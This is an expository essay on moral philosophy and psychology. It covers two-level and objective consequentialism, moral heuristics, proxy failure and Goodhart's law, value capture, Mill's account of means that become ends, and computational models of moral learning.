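The philosopher R. M. Hare built this idea into a theory of moral thinking, which he set out most fully in 1981. At what he called the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they work out which principles would be best to have, and what to do when two conflict. Hare placed real people somewhere between an imaginary archangel, whose superhuman knowledge and lack of bias would let him do all his thinking at the critical level, and a "prole" who could think only at the intuitive level.

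Hare used his two levels of moral thinking to answer cases in which utilitarianism seems to require something terrible, such as killing one innocent person to save several. He could agree that good people are horrified by the idea. In real life, anyone who thinks such a killing is necessary is probably wrong, so it is best for people to have a deep aversion to it. This explains why the aversion is useful, but it does not show that the killing would be wrong if it really did save more lives.

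Railton drew a related distinction in 1984. A subjective consequentialist holds that people facing a choice should try to determine which act would do the most good and then try to do it. An objective consequentialist holds that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good of those available. On the objective view, how people should make decisions is an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one person or situation to another. A father who never thinks about the general good when he reads to his daughter could still be acting rightly on this view. People could also keep improving their decision procedures without changing the criterion of right action.

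### The winning ticket

Bergström (1996), in *Reflections on Consequentialism*, thinks this separation goes too far. He imagines that he is about to spend a free afternoon at the cinema. With the same money he could buy lottery ticket 4711, which will in fact win a million dollars, and give the winnings to Oxfam. Buyers may choose their number, so he could ask for that one. Objective consequentialism then implies that he ought to buy ticket 4711 and that it would be wrong to see the film.

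He cannot know which ticket will win, but a defender of objective consequentialism cannot object to the example on that ground, because she has insisted that a criterion of rightness need not be usable. Bergström finds the result unacceptable because he thinks moral norms exist to guide action. On his view, if someone ought to perform an act because it has a certain property, she must be able to find out which act has it.

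Many consequentialists avoid the result by judging acts by their expected consequences instead of their actual ones. As far as the buyer can tell, ticket 4711 is no better than any other unsold ticket, so on this view he has no duty to choose it. The right act varies with the evidence, but the standard stays the same, just as a single dosing rule for paracetamol gives different doses for children of different weights.

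### An employee who tells the truth

The criterion of right action and the decision procedure can still conflict when rightness depends on expected value. In a case of Hooker's, an employee's boss asks whether she left work early yesterday. She did, and she is nearly certain that the truth will annoy her boss and cause tension between them, and that a lie would never come out. Since no disaster threatens, the rules that consequentialists recommend require honesty, and she tells the truth. But lying had the higher expected value, so act-consequentialists must say that she acted wrongly, even though she followed the procedure they recommend.

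They reply that these are answers to different questions. People should use the decision procedure that does the most good. An act is right only if no available alternative is better. Whether anyone should blame the employee depends, like everything else, on whether blaming her would do good, which it probably would not.

Hooker grants that these three answers are consistent but finds the combination very hard to believe. It implies that if blame were useful, people should blame someone who followed the recommended procedure and also did the right act. He thinks that a wrong act deserves blame unless the person has an excuse, and that nobody deserves blame for an act that was not wrong. He prefers rule-consequentialism, which counts an act as wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose widespread adoption would have the greatest expected value. On this view, the employee's honesty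 was right.

An act-consequentialist could accept Hooker's view of blame and treat following the best procedure as an excuse. This is convincing when the agent could not have known better. If a doctor follows the best guidelines and her patient has an allergy that no test could have detected, we can regret the choice of drug without blaming her. The employee's excuse is less ordinary, because she could see that a lie would do more good. She would have to say that a person ready to lie in such cases would also lie in many others where it did harm. That seems a fair defence of her character, but the act-consequentialist must still call her honest answer wrong.

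Critics of rule-consequentialism ask why anyone who cared about consequences would forbid an act that has the best ones. Hooker answers that he accepts the theory because he thinks it fits our considered moral beliefs better than its rivals do, not because he starts from the premise that good consequences matter most. Even on this theory, a person could follow her rules faithfully and be mistaken about which rules are best.

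### Answering an easier question

Philosophers discuss which heuristics people should use, while psychologists study the ones they do use. In 2002 Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick proposed that many heuristics work by attribute substitution, in which a person who wants to judge one thing (the target attribute) instead judges something easier (the heuristic attribute), often without noticing.

In one experiment, people estimated how many words in four pages of a novel end in "-ing", and how many have "n" as their second-to-last letter. Most gave a higher number for "-ing". This can't be right, because every word that ends in "-ing" has "n" as its second-to-last letter. People had probably replaced "How many are there?" with "How easily can I think of some?", and words ending in "-ing" come to mind more easily.

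Sunstein (2005), a legal scholar, argues that moral heuristics are pervasive and produce moral errors. Someone who is unsure what morality requires may ask instead what a trusted religious leader thinks, or how outraged she feels. Many everyday moral rules generalise from cases where they work well, and Sunstein thinks people go wrong when they apply a rule where the original reason for it is missing.

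Sunstein's examples of moral heuristics include the rule against knowingly causing a death. Suppose two companies each have ten million customers. Company A knows that its product will kill ten of them, while company B knows that its product carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Each company could have removed the danger for $100 million. Both expect ten deaths, but Sunstein predicts, without data, that people would punish company A more severely. He suggests that people condemn anyone who knowingly causes death, and that a definite number of victims triggers this reaction more strongly than a small probability does.

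Sunstein does not conclude that people should give up such rules. They might do even worse by judging each case on its merits, particularly when their own interests are involved.

### Air bags and punitive damages

In a 2003 study, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different air bags. In a serious accident, drivers of car A had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag would kill them as it deployed. Out of 10,000 drivers in serious accidents, about 200 would die in car A and 101 in car B. More than two-thirds of participants chose car A. They had not misunderstood the figures, because people preferred the lower risk when they chose between 2% and 1.01% with no mention of the air bag. Koehler and Gershoff found similar results with vaccines and smoke alarms.

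Researchers call the extra danger from an air bag itself a betrayal risk, because the air bag is supposed to protect the driver. Sunstein thinks the participants who rejected the air bag with this risk were following a rule against rewarding betrayals of trust. The rule makes sense for babysitters and security guards, but an air bag cannot be disloyal, and here the rule led people to choose almost twice the risk of death.

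Another of his examples comes from two experiments that he and several colleagues published in 2000 on punitive damages, the sums a court orders a wrongdoer to pay on top of compensation. Economists often argue that penalties should be higher when wrongdoers are less likely to be caught. If a company does $1 million of harm each time but has to pay only half the time, it should pay $2 million when it does pay, so that on average it bears the full cost of the harm.

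In the first experiment, participants read about a case of wrongdoing and chose an award. The probability of detection varied widely between participants but made no difference to the awards, even though the instructions drew attention to it. In the second, participants evaluated officials' decisions to lower penalties because detection was likely, or to raise them because it was unlikely. Strong majorities disapproved of both. Sunstein suggests that people had asked how outrageous the conduct was instead of what the penalty would achieve.

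### What is the heuristic for?

Anyone who believes in retribution will object that these participants were right to ignore the chance of catching the wrongdoer, because a penalty should match what he did. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gave another reason to excuse them. Jurors know that their task is to decide what this defendant deserves, and a probability of detection is of little use to them unless they also know how much wrongdoing higher penalties would prevent.

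The legal scholar Barbara Fried raised the general problem that a heuristic is a means to something, so we cannot call an intuition a heuristic without already knowing what it is a means to. When people estimate the number of words in a novel, everybody agrees that the aim is to get the number right. But suppose someone says that a company should never knowingly make a product that will kill ten people. This might be a rule of thumb for saving lives or a moral principle in its own right, and we cannot tell which from the intuition itself.

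Fried gives the example of a small child who has fallen down a well. The public will spend millions on the rescue and endanger the rescuers, yet nearly everyone would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save a hundred lives. This looks like a bad way to save lives. But perhaps people also think it is wrong to stand by while a particular child dies, and would still think so after careful reflection. If so, their concern for the child is something else they value, not a misfiring shortcut to saving as many lives as possible.

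Koehler and Gershoff make a similar point about their own experiment. A death caused by an air bag can destroy a family's trust in car makers and safety agencies, and make people feel more vulnerable in general, so it may be reasonable to accept some extra risk to avoid one. It is fair to say that drivers may care about more than survival, but this is less convincing as a defence of the choices participants made. Those who chose car A accepted a hundred extra deaths from impact for every air-bag death they avoided, so an air-bag death would have to be a hundred times as bad as an ordinary one to justify their choice.

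Some of Sunstein's allies were willing to name the moral standard that heuristics approximate. The psychologist Jonathan Baron argued that researchers cannot identify biases without a theory of good judgement, and offered utilitarianism as that theory. Peter Singer thought that moral heuristics help utilitarians answer the old objection that their theory would sometimes permit framing an innocent man. If our intuition against framing him is only a rule of thumb, it is weaker evidence against the theory. But as Sunstein noted, opponents of utilitarianism can say that maximising well-being is the heuristic, one that is usually right but sometimes badly wrong. Psychology cannot settle which side has the correct standard.

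Sunstein tried to avoid taking sides by relying on what he called weak consequentialism, the view that social consequences are relevant, other things being equal, to what the law should do. In his reply to critics, he maintained that we can identify moral errors without endorsing any contentious moral view or making controversial claims about moral truth.

This approach works for some of Sunstein's cases. If people punish two companies differently only because the risk was described differently, hardly any moral theory will support them. It does not work for punitive damages because, as the legal scholar Matthew Adler pointed out, a person can agree that consequences matter and still think that desert outweighs them. To show that the participants were wrong, Sunstein needs the stronger claim that consequences sometimes outweigh desert, which many retributivists deny.

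The psychologists David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggested a more modest test, on which a judgement is mistaken if it depends on something the person herself would regard as irrational. They cite evidence that people believe they punish to deter future crimes, but that their judgements follow the seriousness of the crime and ignore what would deter, which makes those judgements mistaken by their own standard. Adler adds that even a philosopher who denies that there are moral facts can speak of heuristics in this way, by treating the target as whatever the person would attend to after full reflection.

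On this test, the experiments show that quick judgements differ from considered ones, but not that the considered ones are closer to the good. A person's whole considered outlook might be mistaken, and her quick reaction might be the better guide if experience has trained it well.

### *Bounded Morality*

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, take a target as given and ask how far an agent with limited time, information and computing power will fall short of it. They begin with everyone and everything that matters morally, and the ways in which these affect one another. A function U gives the total welfare at each moment. It adds up how well each individual is doing, with further terms for pairs who affect each other. The true value of a course of action, M\*, is the sum of welfare over all future periods:

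M\* = U(0) + γU(1) + γ²U(2) + …

Here U(0) is welfare now, U(1) is welfare one period later, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later welfare count for less.

A real agent cannot calculate M\*, so she uses an approximation with limited "depth" (how many periods ahead she looks) and "breadth". Moral regret is the loss she should expect from using the approximation instead of the full calculation.

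Suppose only five periods matter and there is no discounting. Option A yields 5 now and −2 in each of the four later periods. Option B yields 1 in all five. The table shows which option looks better to agents who count different numbers of periods.

| Periods counted | Total for A | Total for B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 | A |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | A |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | B |
| 4 | −1 | 4 | B |
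| 5 | −3 | 5 | B |

Someone who looks only at the present chooses A. Over all five periods, A totals −3 and B totals 5, so her regret is 5 − (−3), or 8. She still chooses A if she looks one period ahead, but if she looks two periods ahead, she chooses B and her regret falls to zero. People with the same values can also disagree in this model. Someone who counts two periods will recommend A and someone who counts three will recommend B, although both would recommend B if they could see all five.

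Kanwal and colleagues describe breadth as how much of the moral world an agent takes into account, including which people, animals and future generations. Their formal definition is narrower. An agent with low breadth still takes everyone into account, but she puts individuals into groups and must treat everyone in a group alike. For example, a father might set a single bedtime for two children. An early bedtime is worth 3 to the younger child and 1 to the older, for a total of 4. A late one is worth −2 to the younger and 4 to the older, for a total of 2. The early bedtime is therefore the best single one, but separate bedtimes would give 3 + 4 = 7, so his regret is 3.

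Breadth and depth both use limited resources, so an agent often must trade some of one for more of the other. Kanwal and colleagues conclude that utilitarianism, deontology and other ethical theories are efficient strategies for different kinds of problem, rather than competing accounts of moral truth. They add that an AI system built to imitate human judgements may inherit human limits.

A deontologist has little reason to accept this description of her theory. The model measures every strategy by the total welfare it produces over time, roughly as a consequentialist would. She may think she should keep a promise because she made it, not because keeping promises is an easy way to approximate M\*. Fried's question about Sunstein's heuristics also applies here.

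Which choice is a mistake also depends on the discount factor, and how much the future should count is itself a moral question. If γ is 0.5 in the example with five periods, the later losses shrink so much that A is worth 3.125 and B only about 1.94, so the person who looked only at the present would have chosen correctly.

Kanwal and colleagues state that they assume a fixed moral objective and do not argue for any particular values. By "moral progress" they mean doing better by that objective within the same limits, not converging on a uniquely correct morality. Their approximation uses the true welfare function, so it allows only for errors that come from grouping individuals together or not looking far enough ahead. It could measure what a parent loses by thinking only about this school year, but not by valuing the wrong things.

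## Values and the proxies that stand in for them

A parent who judges how her son is doing by his school marks may come to want good marks for their own sake. She first looked at them because she wanted him to learn and be happy. A few years later, she is delighted when he gets an A in a subject that bores him, and she would be sorry if he dropped it for one he loved. She may have lost sight of what she cared about, or she may now care about something new.

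### Two tests for a proxy

To find out whether someone wants a feature for its own sake, we can ask her whether she would still want it without the thing it stands for, and whether she would want that thing without the feature. If she answers no to the first question and yes to the second, she does not want the feature for its own sake.

Most people would answer this way about money. They would not want banknotes that nobody accepted, and they would gladly have the house and the holidays without paying. The parent would probably say the same about marks. She would stop caring about them if the school handed them out by lottery, and she would not miss them if her son were learning a lot at a school that gave none. The lottery case assumes that universities would stop trusting the marks too, since otherwise she would still have a reason to want high ones.

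Reputation can be both a proxy and something wanted for itself. A surgeon may value her reputation as evidence that she is good at her work. Apart from the fees, she would not want it if she were incompetent, and she would choose skill over praise if she could have only one. But she may also mind being good and unrecognised, even if she lost no patients. In that case, she also wants deserved recognition for its own sake.

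The tests give no clear answer for pleasure. Suppose a harmless pill would keep the boy content whatever happened to him, even if he lost all his friends. His mother might refuse to give it to him, which suggests that she values his contentment as a sign that his life is going well. Yet if he were dying and she could do nothing else for him, she would give him the pill, which suggests that she also wants his contentment for its own sake. The second test doesn't help either, because she may be unable to say whether she would want him to live well without any pleasure if she doubts that such a life could be good. Her answers fit both hedonism and the view that friendship is good in itself. A hedonist would say that pleasure doesn't stand for anything further, and that she refuses the pill only because she can't quite believe it is harmless. Someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would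 say that the boy would be losing something, whether or not he felt the loss.

The tests show only what a person wants. If a miser would still want his gold even if it bought nothing, then gold is not a proxy for him, but it may still not be worth having. The tests are also hard to apply when someone knows what a proxy stands for only through the proxy itself, as when people use later moral opinion as a proxy for moral truth.

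### Signs, parts and causes

A feature can go with a value because it is a sign, a part or a cause of that value. Browning and Veit (2024), in *Animal welfare science, performance metrics, and proxy failure*, give an example where these are easy to confuse. When animal welfare science began in the late 1970s, many scientists thought it unscientific to talk about what animals feel. Researchers who wanted to be taken seriously therefore measured stress, using heart rate and levels of certain hormones in the blood or faeces.

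The hormone level is a proxy, and nobody would care about it if it were unrelated to the animal's welfare. Stress itself is only one part of welfare, and Browning and Veit think the focus on it is one reason researchers overlooked animals' positive experiences for so long. A larger enclosure may improve an animal's welfare, but it is neither a sign of welfare nor a part of it.

Each confusion leads to a different mistake. A zookeeper who mistook a low hormone level for welfare might be satisfied with a drug that lowered the hormone and did nothing else. If she thought welfare was only freedom from stress, she might keep her animals calm but give them nothing to enjoy. And if she valued space for itself, she might keep enlarging the enclosure after the animals had stopped benefiting.

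### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Even a person who never confuses a proxy with a value will usually get less than the proxy promises. Suppose the parent is choosing a summer camp by its reviews. Let V be how good a camp would be for her son, on a scale where camps have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The review score P is V + N, where N is noise, meaning error that varies at random. V and N are independent and normally distributed, and N has mean 0 and variance s². The value she should expect from a camp with score p follows in two lines:

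Cov(V, P) = Var(V) = 1, and Var(P) = 1 + s²

Expected V, given P = p, is p × Cov(V, P) / Var(P) = p / (1 + s²)

The second line uses the standard result that if two quantities are jointly normal with mean 0, the best estimate of one is the other multiplied by this ratio. A camp that scores 2 has an expected value of 2/2, or 1, if the noise has variance 1, and 2/4, or 0.5, if the noise has variance 3.

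Nobody has cheated, and the errors average out to zero across all camps. But a camp can score highly by being good or by being lucky in its reviewers, so when the parent picks out high scores she also picks out lucky errors. The gap between a camp's score and its expected value grows as she selects for higher scores. With a noise variance of 1, a camp that scores 4 has an expected value of 2, so it falls short of its score by 2, while a camp that scores 2 falls short by 1. The camp that scores 4 is still the better choice. She should pick the camp with the highest score but expect its value to be lower than that score.

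*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) lists this effect among several ways in which a proxy can mislead. In another, a relationship that holds over the usual range fails at the extremes. For example, pupils who do more homework may generally learn more, but those who do the most are too tired to learn. The option that scores highest on the proxy may then not be the best one.

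### When pursuit of the proxy breaks the link

The parent's choice of camp does not change how well reviews reflect quality. A proxy becomes less reliable when people act on the proxy itself. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi, afraid of plague, offered a reward for every dead rat. Residents brought in so many that the bodies became a nuisance, so the officials began to pay one cent per tail instead. Soon people noticed live rats without tails in the city. Some residents bred rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats, and the rat population surged.

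Economists know this as Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about monetary policy in 1975. The law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." John and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in firms, in evolution and in the brain, and they call it proxy failure. In their terms, a regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents by a proxy for it. In Hanoi, the officials were the regulator, having fewer rats was the goal, residents were the agents and rat tails were the proxy.

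They think there is a pressure towards failure when the agents' performance on the proxy has consequences for them and some ways of raising the proxy do not serve the goal. Suppose a school starts to pay its teachers by their pupils' exam marks. A teacher can spend an hour explaining fractions well, which improves both learning and marks. She can also let the class follow up a question that will never be in the exam, which improves only learning, or drill them in the exam's format, which improves only marks. Before the pay scheme, marks were a fair guide to learning because most of what raised one raised the other. Now she has a reason to spend more time on drill and less on the children's questions, so marks can go up while learning goes down.

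The officials could hardly have avoided using a proxy. They could not count the rats in the sewers, and they could not have worked out whom to pay even from a perfect count. They also could not foresee every way of earning the reward. John and colleagues add that anyone who has to choose consistently between options needs to rank them, and so tends to reduce many considerations to a single number.

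The pressure does not always make a proxy diverge from its goal. A company that rewards its staff for something that makes no money will have to change the scheme or go bankrupt. Some proxies are also hard to raise without achieving the goal. When a proxy does fail, the agents need not have intended to cheat. For example, on John and colleagues' account, addictive drugs raise the level of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses as one of its proxies for value, and so lead the brain to overvalue taking the drug.

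Several commentators on the article explain the trouble differently. Bruce Burns points out that heuristics such as judging by how easily examples come to mind don't get worse with use, because a person's memory has no aims that conflict with her own. Burns thinks rat tails might have worked reasonably well if the residents had cared about reducing the rats as much as the officials did, so the remedy may sometimes be to align people's aims rather than find a better proxy. That remedy is plausible for Hanoi, but it would not help the addict, whose difficulty does not come from anyone else's aims.

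José-Miguel Fernández-Dols argues that the problem lies in the goal, because no concrete measure can capture goals as abstract as justice or sanctity. He also argues that institutions can last for centuries with measures that plainly don't work, as long as people believe the measures work. If he is right, an institution's survival is poor evidence that its proxies are sound.

Browning and Veit are more hopeful. They would measure animal welfare with a few carefully chosen proxies for different aspects of it, so that no single one matters too much. David Haig suggests that people may do better work if they don't know exactly how others will judge it. But he also points out that hidden criteria make it easier for the judge to be unfair. If a school kept its marking scheme secret, for example, students would find it harder to tailor their work to the scheme, but teachers would find it easier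 to mark unfairly.

### Value capture

Unlike the Hanoi residents, who wanted the money all along, the parent who now wants marks has changed what she wants. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a European holiday that Nguyen's relative took with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends would not go to the opera because it involved too few steps, and they cancelled dinners when they had not reached their daily goal. Nguyen guesses that they never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

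C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for what happens when someone's values are rich and subtle, or still forming, and her surroundings offer her a simplified version of them, often a number. She doesn't adapt this version to herself, and it comes to dominate her reasoning in that part of her life. People who join Twitter to make friends may end up counting followers, and people who go into philosophy for love of wisdom may end up wanting publications in highly ranked journals.

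Using a measure as a heuristic is not value capture if the person keeps checking whether it serves the value it stands for. Someone who wants to feel less stiff and clumsy might aim for a set number of steps each day, ask herself after a few months whether she feels any better, and drop the target if she doesn't.

Some people whom a measure captures will say that they now value different things. Others describe their values in the same words as before but apply those words differently. A scholar may sincerely say that she cares about truth and understanding, yet judge every article she writes by how often others cite it. The two tests for a proxy would miss her case. If we asked whether she wanted citations without understanding, she would honestly say no.

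Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened when *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before that, schools had different missions, such as research or serving poor communities, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, most applicants simply tried to get into the highest-ranked school. A school that kept to an unusual mission fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, so most schools gave theirs up. The administrators may have kept their own values and responded to the pressure, as people do in proxy failure, but most applicants seemed to care about the ranking itself.

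People can adopt a measure as their goal even when nobody rewards them for meeting it. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life, and its makers warned in a long report that it was a gross oversimplification. According to the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, governments largely ignored the report and became very keen to rise in the ranking, although doing so brought no concrete reward.

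### Nguyen's case that capture is a loss

People often buy a Fitbit hoping it will take hold of them and get them walking. If they agree to this and are happy with the result, it is not obvious what they have lost. Nguyen's argument, which draws on the philosopher Elijah Millgram, is about fit. He does not object to values coming from outside, since everyone gets values from parents and friends, and he is undecided about whether capture violates a person's autonomy.

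1. People find out which particular goals suit them by living with a goal for a while, noticing whether they feel engaged or bored, and adjusting it.
2. A person's life tends to go better when her goals suit her temperament and circumstances.
3. Large institutions need measures that mean the same thing everywhere and that anyone can apply. Such measures leave out what differs from person to person, and individuals cannot adjust them.
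4. So someone who takes over such a measure unchanged gives up the process of adjustment, and will probably live by a goal that suits her less well.

Nguyen illustrates the first two steps with his own experience of rock climbing. At first he tried to advance up the standard scale of difficulty, as most beginners do, and was miserable. He then began to look for elegant climbs and to do them as delicately as he could, and he came home from trips happy. For the third step he borrows an example from the historian Theodore Porter. The English once measured land in hides, a hide being enough land to support an average family. The measure was useful, but only locals who knew the soil and the weather could apply it. An acre is the same size everywhere, so a distant official can use it, but acreage alone doesn't show how many people the land will feed.

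This argument does not assume that the captured person is unhappy. Nguyen says that she can be wholehearted and full of energy, like a businessman who cares only about money. Her consent does not solve the problem, because the problem is with the values she has consented to. He does not think that capture is always wrong, because clear shared targets also have benefits, which may outweigh the harm for purposes such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions.

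Nguyen's argument shows that a contented person may well have missed goals that would have suited her better. Her contentment is weak evidence against that if she has never tried other goals. But if she has tried them, as Nguyen did with climbing, and likes counting steps best, she has done the adjusting he recommends, and his argument gives no reason to think she has lost anything. Anyone who still thinks she has lost something must believe that a life can be worse in ways the person living it would never feel.

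### Mill on means that become ends

John Stuart Mill described the same kind of change more than a century earlier and thought it could be a very good thing. In *Utilitarianism* (1863), he argues that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He thinks the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he has to explain why people also seem to desire money and virtue for their own sake.

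Mill points out that money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles. People want it for what it buys. But because they associate it with those things, they come to want it for itself, sometimes more than they want to spend it. He says money has then become part of their happiness, as music or health may be. The same can happen with power, fame and virtue. He thinks life would be poor if people could not acquire pleasures this way, since the acquired ones may last longer than the original ones and even be more intense.

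In *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore (1903) called Mill's claim that money can become part of happiness "contemptible nonsense". Mill had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and coins are neither. Moore accused him of passing off a means to happiness as a part of it, and of confusing what people desire with what is desirable.

There are two ways to defend Mill. He also calls these acquired goods "sources of pleasure", so he may mean only that the miser enjoys the thought of having money, whether or not he spends it. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) gives the other reading, that virtue can be part of a person's happiness. If a thief empties the miser's vault and the miser never finds out, he has lost no happiness on the first reading, because he enjoys the thought of his gold as much as ever, but on the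 second he has lost part of his happiness without noticing. The second reading avoids Moore's joke about the coins, but it is hard to reconcile with Mill's definition of happiness.

Mill approved more of some means becoming ends than of others. Love of money, power or fame often makes people harmful to others, so he would tolerate it only until it did more harm than good to the general happiness. He wanted people to love virtue for itself as strongly as possible, because nothing makes a person more of a blessing to others. He also thought that if a man keeps doing something out of habit after he has stopped enjoying it, this gives no reason to consider it good in itself.

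### Mistake or new value

A boy might start reading novels because his teacher says it will improve his marks, and come to read them for their own sake. Another might want good marks in mathematics as evidence that he understands it, and come to want only the marks, choosing courses that cover what he already knows. Each now wants for itself something he first wanted for the sake of something else, but most people would say that the first boy has gained and the second has lost. The way their wants developed does not explain this difference, so the explanation has to come from some view of what is good for them.

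A hedonist would compare pleasures. The first boy may enjoy novels for the rest of his life, while the second enjoys his marks for an afternoon and worries about them for months. If the marks did make the second boy happier than mathematics would have, he has made no mistake. But on this view only pleasure is good in itself, so neither novels nor marks have become good in themselves.

Boyd could say that the reader has discovered something worth wanting before he wanted it. Boyd's cluster of things that meet human needs includes art but not marks, so the second boy is wrong to want marks for their own sake, however much they please him. If Hobbes is right that "good" is only a name for what a person desires, neither boy can be mistaken, and each has a new value.

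Railton would ask what each boy would want himself to want if he knew all the facts and reasoned well. This seems to favour the reader, but a fully informed miser might want himself to go on loving gold. George Ainslie, another commentator on John and colleagues, proposes a simpler sign for addictions. He thinks that people prefer them only temporarily, unlike ordinary goals, as when someone wants a drink in the evening and regrets it in the morning. This works for many addictions, but a miser's love of gold can be very steady.

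New values can arise under a fixed standard. The standard might be that people live well when they succeed in worthwhile pursuits they care about. Reading would then become good for the first boy in a new way once he came to love it. But "worthwhile" has to exclude some pursuits, or collecting marks would also qualify.

In a case John and colleagues discuss, whether a proxy has failed depends on whose goal we have in mind. Sweetness evolved as a sign of energy in food. The sweetener aspartame tastes about 200 times as sweet as sugar, so a drink can be very sweet and contain almost no energy. For a body that needs energy, the proxy has failed. But people buy the drink because they want the sweetness without the calories, so it meets their goal.

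Anyone who says that John and Shelley went wrong on their holiday must likewise say which goal they failed to reach. It might be what they used to want, what they would want after reflection, or what is good for them regardless of what they want. Their earlier wants cannot be enough, because by that measure the boy who came to love novels also went wrong.

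## How people learn to judge what is good

The boy who came to love novels and the friends who came to care about their step counts all changed what they valued. It would be odd to say that they all learned something, because learning implies getting something right, which is why nobody can learn that Paris is in Spain. *Moral Learning* (Railton, 2017) starts from this point. If people learn to judge what is good, their later judgements must succeed in some way that their earlier ones did not. A psychologist who wants to study moral learning therefore seems to need a theory of what is good first.

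### Six marks of a moral point of view

Railton thinks she can leave most of the theory aside. Scientists who defend rival hypotheses still share standards of inquiry, and he thinks that people with rival moral views do too. On his account, moral thinking has six marks:

1. It is impartial between people.
2. It is general, and not only about this person or this occasion.
3. It is consistent, so it treats like cases alike.
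4. It does not rest on anyone's special authority.
5. It guides what people think and do.
6. It takes account of harm and benefit to everyone whom an act affects or might affect.

Science shares the first five, but the sixth is specific to morality. Railton claims only that every major tradition gives harm and benefit some weight, not that they are all that matters, as some utilitarians claim.

Suppose a three-year-old boy objects to hitting only when he is the one being hit. At five, he objects no matter who is hit, and says hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. By Railton's criteria he has learned something, and a psychologist can conclude this without deciding whether utilitarianism is true.

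The marks are not quite neutral, since Euthyphro, who thought the pious is whatever the gods love, would reject the fourth. They also leave many disagreements unsettled. One person may think punishment should fit the crime and another that it should deter, and both may be impartial, consistent and concerned about harm. The marks are more useful for recognizing that a child has begun to think morally than for deciding which of two thoughtful adults is nearer the truth.

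### Three ways to change one's mind about an act

Suppose the parent corrects her son's manners in front of his friends. She has done this since he was five, and it seems good to her because he always went quiet and behaved. He is now thirteen, and it humiliates him.

Many theories of learning start from prediction error, the difference between what a person expected and what happened. In a simple version, the parent stores one number for how good it is to correct him in company. After each occasion she moves it part of the way towards the latest result:

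new value = old value + learning rate × (result − old value)

Suppose the stored value of correcting him is 6 on a scale from −10 to 10, the learning rate is 0.2, and each correction now has an outcome worth −4 because he storms off. The first error is −4 − 6 = −10, so the stored value falls by 2, to 4. Over the next three bad evenings it falls to 2.4, 1.12 and about 0.1. Correcting him seems like a good idea until after the fifth, when the value falls to about −0.7.

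In model-free learning, the learner stores how well an act has gone in a certain kind of situation, but not why. This takes little effort and works well as long as the world stays the same. When the world changes, the habit can persist after it stops being useful. Railton always flips the light switch at the top of his cellar stairs, even when he is going down to replace the dead bulb. *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (Greene, 2017) describes how a rat that has learned to press a lever for food may keep pressing it even when it has just eaten all it wants.

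In model-based learning, a person builds a picture of what leads to what and judges an act by its expected consequences. If a teacher tells the parent that other boys mimic her son for days after each scolding, she can add this to her picture and decide the same evening to stop, without first going through five bad evenings. But she has to remember more and reason through more steps, and she can make a mistake at any of them. For example, if the teacher has confused her son with another boy, the parent's conclusion has no basis.

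She might also change her mind without learning any new fact, by imagining herself standing where he stands, with his friends watching, and finding the thought unpleasant. Railton thinks that people constantly simulate other points of view, and that this is how they come to count other people's suffering among an act's effects. He distinguishes distress at another person's pain, which she could relieve by looking away, from concern for the person. In the brain studies he cites, a distress-like response begins within 60 to 400 milliseconds of seeing someone in pain, and responses linked to taking that person's perspective soon follow. People more prone to distress than to concern are more likely to withdraw when helping requires a sacrifice.

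In an experiment by Molly Crockett and colleagues, which Railton also cites, adults on the whole paid more to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. Some may have paid to avoid feeling guilty, but a person who gave the stranger's pain no weight would have had little to feel guilty about.

### What a child could infer from watching adults

Children mostly see people make particular choices. Adults seldom tell them how much a cousin's welfare should count against a stranger's. In *Learning a commonsense moral theory*, Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) built a mathematical model of how a child could infer general principles from the choices they see.

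In the model, each person chooses by a sum of this form:

U = (1 − γ) × (own welfare) + γ × (weighted welfare of others)

In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, a number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much a person cares about others compared with herself. How much she cares about a particular person depends on the weights she gives to six principles. These concern herself, her kin, her own group, all people, people with whom she has a direct give-and-take relationship, and members of a wider cooperative community. They call a set of these weights a moral theory.

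Suppose a girl sees her aunt give up 5 units of welfare so that a stranger gains 20. If the aunt chose without error, she values the stranger's welfare at least a quarter as much as her own, because a quarter of 20 is 5. But people sometimes choose in error, so the girl treats each choice as evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Say she first thinks it equally likely that her aunt helps strangers in 80% of such cases or in only 20%. After seeing her aunt help twice, the girl should believe the 80% rate with probability 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or about 94%.

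The model is "hierarchical" because the child also estimates what is typical of each group, so after watching six neighbours she has a fair idea of what a seventh will do. In the simulations, 20 people were split into two groups, and the learner saw mostly her own relatives and group. She soon estimated their weights well but remained unsure about the outsiders.

A learner who knows what other people value must still decide what to value herself. The model includes two ways for her to set her own weights. In external alignment, she moves her values towards those of the people she cares about, starting with whoever brings her up. In internal alignment, she changes her principles to fit her feelings about particular people. Huckleberry Finn, for example, is brought up to think that black people count for little, but he becomes attached to Jim, who has escaped from slavery. His principles then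 conflict with his feelings, and he can resolve the conflict by giving more weight to people outside his group.

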